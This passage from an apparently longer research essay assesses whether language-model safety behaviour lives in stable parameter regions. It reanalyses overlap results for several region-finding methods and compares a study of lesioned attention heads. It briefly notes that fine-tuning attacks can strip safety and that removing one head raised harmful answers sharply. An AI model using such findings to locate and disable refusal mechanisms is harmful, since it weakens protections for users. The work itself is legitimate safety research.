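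Damage can still be informative. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argue that it can constrain models whose internal boundaries are blurred, such as their own models of spelling. Chater argues that each inference from a deficit to a structure has to be judged on its own merits, alongside other evidence. For a safety region, that evidence could include whether different data identify the same region.

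### Ten datasets and four methods

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stable safety region exists. They argue that a useful safety region should meet three conditions: changing it affects the model's safety, changing it leaves other abilities intact, and different sets of harmful requests identify the same region. Earlier work had mostly checked the first two, so they focused on the third.

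They tested four published methods:

- SNIP and Wanda, which they count as one method, score individual weights. SNIP estimates how much a weight affects the loss on refusals, and Wanda how much it affects a matrix's output. The region is the top-scoring share of each matrix, from 1 to 9 per cent.
- SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of a matrix by how much removing them changes the model's internal state. It keeps those that rank highly across all the harmful requests.
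- NLSR trains a LoRA correction to make the model safer and keeps the largest 20 per cent of its entries.
- SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

For each method, Li and colleagues used the original dataset and nine new samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of harmful requests. They measured the agreement between the ten resulting regions as

overlap = number of parts in all ten regions / number of parts in at least one

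They then applied the same method to ordinary instructions to find the parts that matter for general ability, removed those parts from each safety region, and measured the overlap again. The ranges cover different models and thresholds.

| Method | Overlap | Overlap without general-ability parts |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
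| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | No region found | No region found |

SafeLayer works in two stages, and Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first. That stage compares the model's internal states for two harmless requests, does the same for a harmless and a harmful request, and finds the layers where the two comparisons start to diverge. Li and colleagues saw much the same pattern with all ten datasets. The second stage scales the weights in a range of layers and adjusts the range according to how often the model refuses harmless requests. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify them. Its labels agreed closely with a human reader's, but the results did not match the published ones. In Llama 2, refusals peaked when the range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending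 on the set of prompts.

The depth at which a model separates harmful from harmless requests seems fairly stable, but the layers that appear to control refusal depend on the prompts. Researchers who test one small set of prompts, as Zong and colleagues did in each of their searches, could easily mistake the refusal layers they find for a fixed property of the model.

### How much overlap should we expect?

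Li and colleagues say that a perfect method would give an overlap of 1, and they describe most of their results as low to moderate. They suggest that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably. But an overlap of 0.29 sounds worse than it is. If ten regions each contained a random share q of the weights, the expected overlap would be about

q¹⁰ / [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰]

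For regions of 1 per cent, the overlap expected by chance is about 10⁻¹⁹. In a model with 7 billion weights, we would not expect even one weight to appear in all ten regions by chance. SNIP's overlap at this threshold was 0.29 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even NLSR's overlap of 0.01 for Mistral is far above its chance level of about 10⁻⁷, though it is too low to be of much practical use.

The overlap of 0.29 also implies that between 31 and 80 per cent of the weights in each of SNIP's ten regions belong to the core shared by all ten. The regions are all the same size, so the core's share depends on how many regions each of the other weights appears in. It would be 80 per cent if each appeared in only one region, and 31 per cent if each appeared in nine.

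Requiring agreement among ten regions is also a strict test. Suppose the important weights each have a 90 per cent chance of being selected on any dataset. Two regions would then have an overlap of about 0.82, but all ten would have an overlap of only 0.35 (0.9¹⁰). Weights near a sharp cut-off will move in and out of the region even if their importance hardly changes.

From these numbers, the safety region appears to have a shared core with unstable edges. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that a safety region is a rough area without a precise boundary. They also suggest that safety may depend on different parts of the model for different inputs, or that freezing the region may lead other neurons to compensate. The overlaps don't rule out these last two explanations, but they don't particularly support them.

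However, random weights are too easy a baseline. Some weights probably score highly on any text, because they are large or receive strong inputs, and they would create a shared core that had nothing to do with safety. This is a real problem, because removing the general-ability parts reduced the overlap. For SNIP at the 1 per cent threshold, it fell from 0.29 to between 0.17 and 0.20, which is still far above chance. But Li and colleagues identified the general-ability parts from one dataset, so some will have narrowly missed the cut-off and stayed in the safety regions.

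The answers in the datasets could also create a core, because SNIP and Wanda used data that paired every harmful request with a refusal, and refusals tend to use the same few phrases. Some of the shared weights may only help to produce words like "I cannot". A better baseline would repeat the procedure with ten sets of harmless requests paired with the same refusals. If the resulting regions overlapped with each other and with the safety regions as much as the safety regions overlap with each other, the core would reflect the wording of refusals rather than the recognition of harm.

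The choice of data also limits the pessimistic conclusion. Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection, so they varied much less than their number suggests. Li and colleagues found that the regions SafeNeuron identified in Llama-3-8B-Instruct had nearly converged within one source, but not across two. Adding another sample from PKU-SafeRLHF last reduced the overlap by only 3.3 per cent, whereas adding the original dataset last, which came from a different source, reduced it by 23.7 per cent.

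NLSR's original dataset, by contrast, also came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so a change of subject is unlikely to explain its near-zero result for Mistral. NLSR trains a new correction for each dataset, and training can reach similar behaviour through different weights. The two matrices in a LoRA correction can also change in ways that cancel out, so comparing them entry by entry may miss that two corrections do the same thing.

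Li and colleagues made datasets that each covered one kind of harm. With SNIP and Wanda, kinds of harm that were closer in wording and meaning tended to have more similar safety regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. We would expect this from something like one of Shallice's maps. The evidence is weak, because five kinds of harm give only ten pairs and the correlations for SafeNeuron were only 0.12 to 0.28.

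Unstable edges may not matter much to someone who wants to protect a model by freezing weights. By the same limits, all ten of SNIP's 1 per cent regions together cover between 1.1 and 2.8 per cent of the weights. An engineer could freeze all of them and still leave more than 97 per cent of the weights trainable, although a new source of harmful requests might identify more weights to freeze. It is less certain that freezing works. According to Li and colleagues, the original studies of SafeLayer and SafeNeuron found that freezing preserved safety during later training, while the study that introduced the SNIP and Wanda approach found that it did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

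### Shared heads that do not carry the function

A shared core could be real and still not produce the behaviour. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) is a cautionary example from a different subject. The researchers tried to make language models speak like people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. They trained a classifier on transcripts from patients and healthy speakers and on garbled machine text, then switched off attention heads until the classifier rated a model's answer as more likely than not to be of the chosen type.

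The search ranked heads by their individual effects, added them in that order and then removed any that were unnecessary. It succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. Each lesion came from one of two prompts, either a request for the story of Cinderella or a request for instructions for making a sandwich.

In four of the models, the researchers compared nine pairs of lesions that had the same target but came from different prompts. Seven pairs shared heads, and five of those shared well more than expected by chance. In Llama-2-13B-chat, for example, the general aphasia lesions had 77 and 90 heads and shared 24 (an overlap of 0.17), compared with about 4 expected by chance. Some of this agreement is an artefact, because many of the shared heads had tied scores and the search added tied heads in layer order.

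Despite the shared heads, only 1 of the 54 lesions produced its target on the other prompt. Switching off only the heads that a pair had in common never produced the target on either prompt, and the classifier's probability never rose above 0.09. Switching off all the heads from both lesions produced the target on both prompts in only one pair, and the two lesions in that pair had no heads in common. The amount of overlap was therefore a poor guide to whether the lesions affected a common mechanism.

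The lesions did cause general harm on new prompts. The damaged models answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 before the damage. The specific effect, however, did not carry over, much as one would expect from Teuber's distinction.

The lesions failed to transfer partly because of how the search worked. It tested each lesion on a single answer and removed heads until the lesion only just worked, so there was little reason to expect it to work elsewhere. A search for safety-critical heads would be more likely to find a set that generalises if it scored each set on many requests, but the researchers would still need to test that set on requests from another source.

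Directions in activation space transferred better than lesions. The researchers steered each model with the difference between its average internal states on one type of aphasic speech and on healthy speech. On new prompts, the classifier detected the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned models. Steering had an advantage in this comparison, because each direction came from dozens or hundreds of transcripts and each lesion came from one answer. Even so, the most stable basis for refusal may be a direction that many different weights can write to, which would fit the earlier evidence that refusal directions survive further training.

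### Editing as evidence of location

Supporters of safety regions can reply that their methods work. Li and colleagues cite findings that training only the safety neurons made a model safer without harming its general abilities, and that removing a single attention head increased the rate of harmful answers 16-fold. They stress that their own results do not contradict these findings.

Some of these interventions are better evidence than others. An improvement from training a safety region is weak evidence about where refusal was before, because the training may create a new way of refusing instead of strengthening the old one. Wang and Veitch similarly found that optimised edits often worked at random heads. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports that researchers could often change a fact by editing a layer other than the one where tracing had located it.

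Removing an attention head gives better evidence than swapping about whether the model needs it, but it can't show whether safety training changed the head. Region-finding methods that score an existing model have the same limitation, since they identify weights that matter now, whether or not training altered them.

A block swap could test whether the weights selected most consistently are also the most important. In a safety-trained model, a researcher could reset only the core, meaning the weights that all ten datasets selected, to its base-model values. For comparison, the researcher would make two other hybrids, one with weights reset from the unstable edges, which only some datasets selected, and one with weights reset from outside the regions. Both would match the core in the number of weights reset and in how far training had moved them. The researcher would then test all three hybrids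 on requests from a source not used in the search. If resetting the core removed far more refusals than either comparison, the core would be important for what safety training added. If resetting the edges removed just as many, the most consistently selected weights would not be the most important ones.
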